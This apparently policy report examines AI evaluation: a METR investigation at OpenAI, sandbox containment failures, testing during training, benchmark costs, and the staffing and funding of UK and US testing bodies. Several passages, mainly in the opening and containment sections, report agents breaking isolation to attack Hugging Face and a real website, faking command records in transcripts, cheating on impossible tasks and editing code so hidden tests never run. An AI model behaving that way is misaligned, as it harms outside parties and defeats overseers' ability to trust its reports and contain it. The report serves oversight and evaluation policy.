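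GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. It also overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, since in about 7% of them an agent had faked the record of at least one command. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments.

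TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) objected that the company being tested also supplied the tool and the funding. OpenAI did supply the tool, but the claim about funding needs qualifying because METR accepted credits and no payment. TNW also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said that the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". Having another company's model reread a sample would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines could have avoided that problem.

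OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The company allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, apart from removals disclosed in the report. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but the investigators stood by their findings.

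This is strong evidence for Chan's point because it comes from investigators who were grateful for their access. The investigation produced far more information than OpenAI's own account would have. Still, OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, provided the main tool and could edit the result. Even with the staff interviews and raw transcripts, the investigation is closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

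### Keeping agents inside the test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate through a shared store of software. Outside evaluators also had containment failures that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 runs. The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

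The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Irregular, the security company, allowed it by mistake. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had told the models they were offline, but a wrong setting connected them to the internet. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one.

Broken tasks contributed to two of these incidents. Wijk and colleagues report that about 30% to 40% of the targets in ExploitGym, the OpenAI benchmark, could not be attacked in the intended way, and that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. In some of the British runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Evaluators usually check that tasks can be solved so that scores are accurate, but with capable agents they also need to do this for safety.

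The British institute now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run. This will make tests somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would be online. Contracts also have to cover these matters. After the two outside incidents, OpenAI began reviewing its rules on isolation, passwords, lowered safeguards, stopping a test and reporting incidents. The institute discovered its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI that its model was involved until 3 August. A contract could require notice within a day, even if the details came later.

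In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that tighter controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Testing during training

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that outside testing should happen during training, because a capable, misaligned model could already do harm then or during the developer's own tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, because the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered that model. Wijk and colleagues also note that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the breach.

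In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside evaluators early versions of its o3 model as well as the version it planned to release. The AI Security Institute proposed in 2024 that evaluators test a model when it overtakes the best existing ones, even if it is still being trained. Testing early versions would give evaluators time to prepare tasks and fix their scaffolds before the final version arrives.

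A half-trained model can behave differently from the finished one, so a good result halfway through training can't replace a test of the final model. The Frontier Model Forum considers open-ended outside assessments most valuable on versions that represent what users will get, because results from other versions may reflect quirks of development. More rounds of testing would also put more pressure on evaluators who already lack time and on developers who have to protect unfinished models.

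A workable compromise would be to run short automatic tests on the developer's own machines at set points in training, with an outside evaluator receiving the logs directly. A fuller outside test would follow a worrying result or the developer's first large-scale internal use of a model, even one it did not plan to sell. The second trigger would have applied to OpenAI's prototype before the company ran many copies of it on a hacking benchmark.

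## What it costs to build and run the tests

An evaluator who tests a model several times during training pays for every run, but needs to write the tasks only once, at least until they wear out. A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

running cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × (model tokens + sandbox + grading)

total cost = running cost + building the tasks + human comparison groups + reading transcripts

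Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for the Princeton leaderboard, or $1.84 a run. They ran most configurations, meaning combinations of model, scaffold and settings, only once. Running each one eight times would raise the total to about $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a survey of prices published in April 2026 by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers.

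Repeating a test eight times is worth paying for to learn whether an agent succeeds every time, but it is poor value for a more precise average. Many researchers can't afford that many repeats anyway. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, ran each model only once. It followed the practice of an older test, on which a single run can cost thousands of dollars.

The $1.84 figure is too low for a current frontier model because it averages over cheap and expensive models from 2025 and includes many short tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives the average cost of a programming task for three agents in November: $6.86 with Gemini 4 Neon, $12.61 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 with Claude Fable 5.2. At the highest of these prices, the login test's 500 runs would cost about $7,700. Grading the repairs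 with the hidden tests costs almost nothing, and running 500 sandboxes for 20 minutes each uses 167 machine-hours, which should cost tens of dollars. If the evaluator tries three scaffolds, each at two effort settings, the bill rises to about $46,000.

For slightly more than $7,700, the evaluator could instead run 530 tasks once each, about the number needed to show that a model with a true success rate of 75% is below the 80% threshold. That would be better evidence than running 100 tasks five times each, but writing the other 430 tasks would cost far more than running them.

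### Prices of published tests

The EvalEval survey converted published costs into the cost of running one agent through a whole test once. It priced the H100, a powerful AI chip, at $2.50 an hour and the weaker A10 at $1.50.

| Test | What the agent does | Price | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handles 50 customer requests | $0.31–$180 | Mostly 2025 models |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 | Mostly 2025 models; highest price from Claude Opus 4.1 |
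| GAIA | Answers 165 questions using the web and other tools | $7.80–$2,829 | Mostly 2025 models; highest price from o3 |
| RE-Bench | Does 7 AI research jobs of up to 8 hours | $140–$840 | Chip time only, without model fees |
| ResearchGym | Attempts 5 research projects three times each | $540–$1,260 | Model fees capped at $10 per attempt |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | o1-preview, from 2024 |
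| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 | o1, from 2024, with o3-mini as judge |

Costs near the top of each range are unusual. Ndzomga found a median cost of $140 for GAIA and $163 for the small version of SWE-bench, and the medians for seven of the leaderboard's tests add up to about $790. But a regulator can't budget from the medians, because the models it most needs to test are usually among the expensive ones.

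The two highest prices depend on models that are no longer frontier models. For one pass through MLE-Bench, o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million, which cost about $2,800 of the $5,500 total. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At those prices, the same tokens would cost about $400. The 1,800 hours of chip time would still cost $2,700, so the total would fall only to about $3,100, and a current agent might use many more tokens.

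The most comparable recent figures for PaperBench come from *ReproBridge* (2026), which also has agents reproduce machine-learning papers. Model fees for one evaluation averaged $392 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, $1,726 with Claude Sonnet 5 and $3,480 with Claude Opus 5, excluding chip time. These figures suggest that a test of this kind still costs thousands of dollars with a strong model, though PaperBench's current cost may differ because it uses different papers. Programming tests can be similarly expensive. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models.

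### Why the prices differ so much

Model prices explain much of the range in cost. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle construction finance, used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens to run 40 tasks five times each. That would cost $0.78 with the cheapest open-weight model and about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. Models also differ in how many tokens they use. In *ReproBridge*, Opus 5 used 3.0 billion and the older Sonnet 4.6 used 8.5 billion, but Opus 5 still cost about 10% more.

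Agents use so much input because a typical scaffold sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps sends about 1.3 million tokens in total and a run of 100 steps sends about 5 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the input. Providers offset this by caching, which means they store text they have already processed and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic cut its price for cached text from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which lowered the cost of running Claude Fable 5.1 on a general set of tests by about $1.40 per task, to $3.76 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

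The choice of scaffold can change the cost of a test without improving the score. Batzner and colleagues found that two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster. Costs can differ widely between agents that use different models. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Effort settings also affect cost. Raising Fable 5.1's setting from lowest to highest made it write 11 times as much text and raised its overall score from 58 to 66.

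The token budget is harder to cut. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. One attack on a simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

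In *ReproBridge*, Opus 5 cost an average of $1.16 per million tokens, counting cached text. At that rate, 500 runs of 10 million tokens each would cost about $5,800, and 500 runs of 100 million each would cost about $58,000. A billion-token attempt at a week-long job would cost about $1,200. Lowering the token limit to save money cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for judging danger.

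*EarlyEval* predicts from the first steps of a run whether it will succeed, and stops the run to save tokens once the prediction is confident enough. This largely preserved agents' success rates on three tests. But the predictor is trained on earlier agents' runs, so it could stop a new model that was about to succeed in an unfamiliar way. Like a reduced set of tasks, the method suits routine checks better than release decisions.

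Some tests, such as MLE-Bench and RE-Bench, are expensive because the agent trains other models during the test. Both are relevant to the threshold for automated AI research. Lower token prices don't reduce the chip time needed for this training, and the EvalEval survey found no general way to shrink such tests without narrowing what they measure.

Grading is usually a small part of the cost, but with an expensive judge model it can exceed the agent's model fees. PaperBench's graders check more than 8,000 requirements. With o3-mini as the judge, this costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the whole test. With o1, it would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is twice the agent's model fees.

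### Tasks, people and secure machines

The EvalEval survey mostly covers the cost of running existing tests. Building a new test also requires specialists to write the tasks, and may require other people to attempt them for comparison. The estimates below assume $100 an hour for a specialist and $30 an hour for a novice, including overheads.

| Item | Quantity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing hacking tasks | 100 tasks, at 8 hours each to write, solve and check | $80,000 |
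| Human baseline for AI research tasks | 71 attempts of 8 hours, as in RE-Bench | $57,000 |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 153 people for 156 hours each | $720,000, plus laboratory and staff |
| Unpublished software flaws | 20 flaws at $50,000–$100,000 each | $1 million–$2 million |
| Computing inside a secure site | One server with eight H100 chips, at ordinary rental prices | $175,000 a year, plus the site |

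The eight hours per task is a guess, and a realistic network or a difficult virology question could take much longer. At eight hours each, the 430 extra login tasks would cost $344,000 to build, more than 40 times the cost of running all 530 once. Development also incurs model fees, which came to $11,364 for *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark about judging scientific ideas.

Finding broken tasks is much cheaper than writing new ones. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 checked tasks for about $0.60 each, so a 500-task benchmark would cost roughly $200 to $400 to check. Evaluators should run these checks routinely, given that one leaked file cost the Princeton group $1,000 in discarded runs. Experts would still have to check tasks in specialised subjects, since an AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the person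 who wrote the answer.

A human baseline records how well people do on the same tasks and how long they take. Without one, an evaluator can report that an agent completed a task but not whether it would have taken a specialist an hour or a week. Baselines cost more as agents take on longer tasks. Having five experts attempt one 20-hour network attack would cost about $10,000, and having five attempt a week-long task would cost about $20,000.

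The laboratory estimate assumes a trial the same size as the one by Hong and colleagues. If all the novices attended every session, they would spend a combined total of nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. Equipment, supplies and the staff who judge the results could bring the total cost above $1 million. A trial of this size could be inconclusive, as the original was, so a better one would probably need more people.

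A written planning exercise like Anthropic's is far cheaper than a laboratory trial. Paying two groups of ten people for two eight-hour days would cost about $9,600 at the same rate, plus fees for the experts who grade the plans. A regulator could use this weaker test for every important new model and run laboratory trials only when models' practical advice improves greatly.

Unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days, are expensive because governments and criminals also want them. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built with serious zero-days. Canal said that one can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A zero-day may also lose its value quickly, because once the software company fixes it, the flaw becomes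 public and models can learn about it. A responsible evaluator would want to report the flaw, which would lead to an earlier fix.

One frontier developer suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself over the open internet. This would save the purchase price, but a capable hacking agent would be searching real systems, which is what went wrong in the July incidents. A safer alternative is to have a model search copies of real software in a sandbox. The evaluator would then pay for tokens and for experts to confirm each flaw, though the test might favour the kinds of flaw that model finds easily.

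Secure facilities are the hardest item to estimate. The $175,000 in the table covers only a year's rental of eight chips at the survey's price. A classified site can't use an ordinary cloud service, and it needs a guarded building, approved equipment and cleared staff. A large frontier model may need several eight-chip servers. Agencies that already have secure computing centres would pay much less than a new body, especially if they shared one site among many tests.

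Reading transcripts adds to the cost. If a specialist reads 50 of the login test's 500 transcripts for half an hour each, this takes 25 hours and costs $2,500. For much longer runs, evaluators need models to do most of the reading. That reading used about $400,000 of credits in the METR investigation at OpenAI.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Whether testing is getting cheaper depends on what the evaluator wants to know. METR (2026) distinguishes the cost of reaching a fixed score from the score a model reaches with the highest reasonable spending.

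Reaching a fixed score is becoming much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, performed about as well overall as September's GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15% of the cost per task. A developer can therefore spend less to check whether a small new model has an ability that larger models already had.

Testing the strongest models has become more expensive, partly because the tests have to become harder. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that running the company's full set of general tests on that model cost $3,013, with an average of $1.67 per task. After the company revised the tests, the model's score fell from 61 to 53 and its cost per task rose to $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

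By November the set had changed again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports 275 million output tokens, which would cost $11,000 at the listed price. The 28.3 billion input tokens would add at least $4,500, even if the cache discount applied to all of them. The total is at least five times the GPT-6 Astra bill, both because the tests are harder and because the model is wordier.

Estimates from AISI suggest that the price per token would have to fall by roughly 70% to 83% in a year for a run at the limit of models' abilities to cost the same at the end of it. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase a year. It also found that the tokens an agent needs grow in proportion to the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A sixfold increase in length therefore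 takes about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens.

Recent price cuts are in that range. OpenAI cut its main prices by 20% and its price for cached input by 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released about two months apart. A 20% cut every two months would lower prices by about 74% over a year. But two releases are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic's and Google's prices may move differently.

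Lower token prices also help attackers. If a threat model includes a criminal group with $10,000 to spend on a break-in, the evaluator should test what an agent can do with $10,000, however many tokens that buys. Cheaper tokens then make the test more thorough without reducing the bill. They do little to reduce the cost of specialists, which is a growing share of the total when tasks take people days to write and attempt.

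### What shared logs could save

The EvalEval survey describes how a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same runs. If all four ran the Princeton leaderboard's full set, they would spend $160,000 in total. If the first published complete logs and the other three relied on them entirely, the total would be $40,000.

That is too optimistic, because the groups would want different models and some independent checks. Suppose half of each later group's runs overlap with the first group's, and each later group reruns a tenth of that half as a check. The three later groups would save $18,000 each, or $54,000 in total, about a third. Reusing results from existing archives could also save large sums. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the results in the *Every Eval Ever* database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars,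 without counting the extra costs of agent tests and repeated runs.

Sharing logs saves less on an unreleased model, since nobody outside the developer has logs for it yet. An evaluator could accept the developer's logs, but the test would then be less independent. Logs from older models are more useful, because reusing them roughly halves the number of runs needed to compare a new model with an older one, provided the set-up stays the same.

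Government institutes could save more by sharing private tasks and human baselines. If three institutes each needed the 100 hacking tasks and the 71 expert attempts in the table, doing the work once would avoid about $274,000 of duplicated labour. But a mistake in the shared tasks would mislead all three, so they should spend part of the saving on a separate team to check the tasks and write a smaller set of its own.

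## The staff and budgets of the bodies that test

Institutes that share tasks and baselines still need their own people to run the tests and interpret the results. They can buy tokens immediately, but hiring someone who can tell whether a failed attack on a simulated network came close to succeeding may take many months. If a law requires more testing than these people can do, models will have to wait to be tested or evaluators will cut the tests short.

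### The jobs in a testing team

The login test involves at least six kinds of work, though one person may do several of them in a small team.

Evaluation engineers write the tasks, tools and scorers. They have to program well and anticipate cheating, such as an agent editing the login program so that the hidden tests never run. Elicitation specialists look for the prompts, scaffold and budget that bring out a model's best performance. Their knowledge goes out of date quickly, because a scaffold that suits one model can hold back the next. A team that is weak at elicitation may not realise it, because the only symptom is a low score.

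Experts in biology, chemistry and security identify which step of an attack stops most people and judge whether a model's advice would get someone past it. They can't easily do one another's work, so a body that covers three kinds of risk needs at least three sets of experts, even if each is busy for only part of the year.

A statistician's work takes fewer hours but has to come first. A statistician could have warned before the login test that 100 programs were too few for the 80% threshold. Once the test has been run, the only remedy is to write more tasks and run it again.

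Infrastructure and security staff run the sandboxes, protect unreleased models and secret tasks, and watch for agents that get out of the test environment. Report writers explain the results to officials who have never seen a transcript, and agree with the developer on which details to leave out.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the 34 posts that CAISSI, the US testing centre, would add if Congress granted the request. The list gives an idea of the mix of posts a government would choose.

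| Post | Number | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| AI research scientists and research engineers | 9 | $143,913 or $169,279 |
| AI evaluations scientists | 5 | $143,913 or $169,279 |
| Senior cyber offence specialists | 2 | $143,913 or $169,279 |
| Computer scientists, data scientists and IT specialists | 8 | $143,913 or $169,279 |
| Members of technical staff | 2 | $143,913 or $169,279 |
| Physical scientists | 2 | $143,913 |
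| AI standards architect | 1 | $143,913 |
| Programme manager and programme analyst | 2 | $143,913 |
| Administrative and technical support | 3 | $77,771 |

The list has no post for a biologist, although NIST gives chemical and biological threats as one reason for the request. The physical scientists could include a chemist, and the centre can borrow biologists from other agencies. But those agencies have their own work, and without a biologist of its own, the centre would struggle to notice that a borrowed test measured the wrong step. The list also has no post titled "statistician", though a data scientist might do that job.

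### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger than CAISSI. ABC News put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. DSIT, the British science department that the institute belongs to, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute began building its team in November 2023, so it has tested roughly a dozen models a year. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, it calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

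The British budget comes to nearly $800,000 per technical employee. An evaluator costs less than that, because the budget also pays for support staff, computing, and research that other countries use for free, including Inspect.

CAISI has had $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The 2026 figure is a maximum, since Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of that for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's actual funding at about $15 million a year by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which covered 2025 and 2026. The 2026 fiscal year ended in September, so without new money the centre would have less to spend in 2027 than before.

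ABC News reported that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. Other staff have also left. Senior researchers may be reluctant to join a body when they don't know who will run it or whether they will be allowed to publish their work.

In its request for 2027, NIST plans eight published reports on frontier models with the extra money and four without it. From 2029 it plans 12 a year with the money and five without. The British institute tests 12 models a year on about three times the budget, so the American tests would probably have to be lighter or cover fewer risks. Twelve reports a year would also not cover every important release, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least five frontier models between September and November 2026. The target is also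 for published reports, which administration officials told the centre in June to pause.

### Why evaluators are hard to hire

Governments can't match private pay. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wants the centre to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry.

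Some people would accept a lower salary for two years but not for a whole career, so two-year tours are a sensible way to get skills that the government can't otherwise afford. But if 100 people served such tours, the centre would have to replace 50 of them every year, and its permanent staff would spend much of their time training newcomers. Some of the temporary staff would also be testing models from companies they hoped to work for next.

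Higher pay would not quickly produce more supervisors. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs training fellowships in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but there were too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to spare could not grow quickly, because each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work fell, so these organisations hired people who could already work alone.

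They found such people mostly by having worked with them before or through a recommendation from someone they trusted. Three-month fellowships were often too short to show whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Some organisations wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. A government body would struggle to copy these methods because it usually has to advertise posts openly and judge applicants by stated criteria.

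The interviews produced impressions rather than measurements, and MATS Research has an interest in finding that the field needs more training. But the account is plausible, and if it is right, NIST's plan may offer too small a premium for the people who are hardest to find. Ten of the 34 posts are in the top pay band on the list, which pays only 18% more than the band below.

Many strong technical candidates for these jobs don't understand how government works, such as which agency has which powers or how a policy gets made, and the people interviewed thought this knowledge came mainly from direct experience. A testing body needs at least a few people with both technical skill and knowledge of government, because a correct finding has little effect if it reaches the wrong official or arrives after the model's release.

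Public bodies also hire slowly. NIST counts its 34 new posts as 25 full-time equivalents in 2027, because it expects vacancies to take up a quarter of the working time. Some larger organisations told MATS Research that internal limits on headcount had stopped them growing when they clearly had the capacity. A bill to give CAISSI a permanent legal basis would also limit its hiring, by capping the number of "critical technical experts", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

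Classified tests further reduce the supply of qualified staff. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and the background checks can take months. Many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign nationals, so a classified benchmark excludes them. A centre could ease the shortage by keeping most tests unclassified and reserving its few cleared specialists for tasks that would reveal real secrets.

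The UK AI Security Institute is evidence that a government can overcome some of these obstacles. It says its special structure within government lets it "operate like a startup", and it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It took about two and a half years to reach 100 technical staff. That is fast for a public body, but a country starting from nothing would still have to pass its testing law years before its own staff could enforce it.

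### How much of the work AI can take over

AI tools already do much of the routine work, including checking tasks for faults, writing harness code and reading transcripts. A specialist who spent half an hour on each of the 500 transcripts from the login test would need 250 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If a model read them all first, and the specialist then checked 50 that it had flagged and a random 50 that it had not, the specialist would need 50 hours.

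That saving makes rare problems easier to miss. If the model overlooked ten cases of cheating among the 450 transcripts it did not flag, the specialist's random sample of 50 of those 450 would contain none of them about 30% of the time.

AI tools are most useful to people who already know the work. Teams at some frontier companies told MATS Research that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, with agents now writing whole software features. Experienced engineers noticed and corrected agents' poor designs, but junior engineers often accepted what the agents wrote, and the resulting code became so tangled that someone had to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and to put more value on judgement about what is worth doing.

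If they are right, a testing body will need fewer staff in total but almost as many senior ones. The shortage of senior staff could even get worse, since juniors have usually become senior by doing the work that agents now do. A public institute might therefore have to employ some juniors mainly to train them, which is hard to justify to a finance ministry.

Other parts of the work have barely changed. Novices in a laboratory trial still have to spend weeks at the bench, and someone has to watch them and judge the results. A named official still has to take responsibility for deciding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators who use a developer's own model to test that developer have to check the model's output more carefully, as the METR investigation at OpenAI showed, which uses up part of the time saved.

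### Rebuilding the Institute for Progress estimate

IFP has estimated what CAISI would need for the tasks it was given in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan does not make testing compulsory, so the estimate is for a government body that tests models by agreement and also does other work. IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute.

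The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards, hold two meetings a year with outside groups and send a small team to international standards bodies. The full version, at $84 million, could run many more tests, repeat them more often and experiment to find the best scaffolds. It could also advise intelligence agencies on what to find out about foreign AI projects, and analyse reports from banks and utilities about attacks carried out with AI.

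The calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal grade in Washington in 2025. Multiplying this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs gives about $350,000 for each full-time post. The multiplier comes from NIST's accounts, where spending excluding outside contracts and grants is 1.78 times salaries.

The table applies the published rates in order. The numbers of posts come from dividing each amount by $350,000.

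| Item | Annual cost | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| *Four workstreams together* | *$52.0 million* | *149* |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 others | $5.2–$8.7 million | 15–25 |
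| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | $5.7–$6.1 million | – |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | $6.3–$6.7 million | – |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs and overhead | $5.0–$5.3 million | – |
| **Total** | **$74–$79 million** | **163–173** |

This is $5 million to $10 million less than the published $84 million. IFP keeps the full calculation in a separate spreadsheet, so the difference may come from items that its written summary leaves out. With the same percentages, reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four other people, and about 185 posts in all. The gap is too small to undermine the estimate, but a legislator should ask what accounts for it.

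About three-quarters of the $52.0 million is for developing and running evaluations. If the other costs are divided in the same proportion, evaluations, including the work on standards, account for about $62 million of the full version's cost. The rest pays for work such as diplomacy and hackathons, which a country could leave out if it only wanted models tested.

### Assumptions that could change the total

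IFP uses one salary for everyone, and acknowledges that this flat rate is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. The two errors roughly cancel out, so they have little effect on the total. If all 36 support staff earned the $77,771 that NIST would pay an administrator, salaries would fall by about $4 million. If 50 senior people each earned $100,000 more than the flat rate, salaries would rise by $5 million, though federal pay rules might not allow this.

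Pay makes a bigger difference. The average salary in NIST's request is about $145,500, a quarter below the think tank's figure. At that average, the same calculation gives about $63 million for the full version. Given what Kratsios told Congress, it is doubtful that enough good evaluators would accept such salaries, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

A more serious problem is the assumption that tests last. IFP expects evaluations to run "for many years" before they need major updates, so the people who build them can later move to running them. The harness and sandboxes may last that long, but the tasks are much less likely to, because they become too easy as models improve, even if they stay secret.

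If tasks need replacing every year or two, the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards will have to keep doing that work. The $84 million already pays for them, so the first year's cost would not change. Later, the centre would need more people to run tests and could not move any of the 70. If it had counted on moving half of them, it would have to hire 35 others, at a cost of about $16 million a year with overhead, contracts and computing.

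The 8% for computing, at most about $5.7 million a year, could also be too little. In July 2026 the British institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. At the model prices in *ReproBridge*, 500 runs of a billion tokens each would cost about $580,000. One test of that size on each of a dozen models would cost $7 million, more than the whole allowance. The allowance is enough for shorter tests, or if developers provide free tokens, as OpenAI did for the METR investigation, but relying on free tokens would make the centre dependent on the companies it was testing.

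The 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs, so the further 10% for overhead may count some of them twice. Without that 10%, the full version would cost about $76 million. But IFP also expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. This reduces the number of posts at CAISSI, but taxpayers still have to pay the other departments' experts. IFP assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do these well, though this would give the centre less basis for challenging a company's results.

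IFP says its estimate of $84 million is on a par with the budgets of similar organisations, and it is close to the British institute's $80 million. This is weak confirmation, because the British institute was one of the bodies IFP used to set the staffing levels. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That seems much too high, unless IFP started from a much larger British figure. American federal spending is only about four times British public spending, so scaling up $80 million gives a little over $300 million.

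### What Congress has considered

To make the amounts comparable, the last column shows how many people each would pay for, including support staff. The calculation uses the think tank's rates, after subtracting overhead, contracts and computing.

| Annual amount | Where it comes from | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for 2026 | 22 |
| $20 million | Bill approved by the House science committee | 44 |
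| $26 million | IFP, limited version | 57 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP, full version | 185 |
| $100 million | Amendment withdrawn from the House bill | 220 |

At these rates, the extra $16 million in NIST's request would pay for 35 posts, close to the 34 that NIST plans. But only about $5 million of it would go on salaries and benefits. Almost $6 million, or 37% of the increase, would go on outside contracts, services and grants, whereas contracts and grants make up less than 9% of the total in the think tank's estimate. NIST would therefore spend less on each employee and contract out more of the work. Contractors can start sooner than new civil servants, but a centre that relies on them needs staff who can judge their work. Many of the same contractors also work for developers.

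The administration's $27 million is an existing $11 million plus the $16 million increase. About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gave the total as $28 million. The extra $1 million seems to be an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, which the slides include in the centre's increase.

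The administration prepared this request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. IFP considers the request a meaningful increase, but too small because it predates those models. The request would pay for roughly the limited version.

The House science committee unanimously approved the centre's own bill on 25 June 2026, in the latest vote on it. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the administration asked for in 2027 alone. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation.

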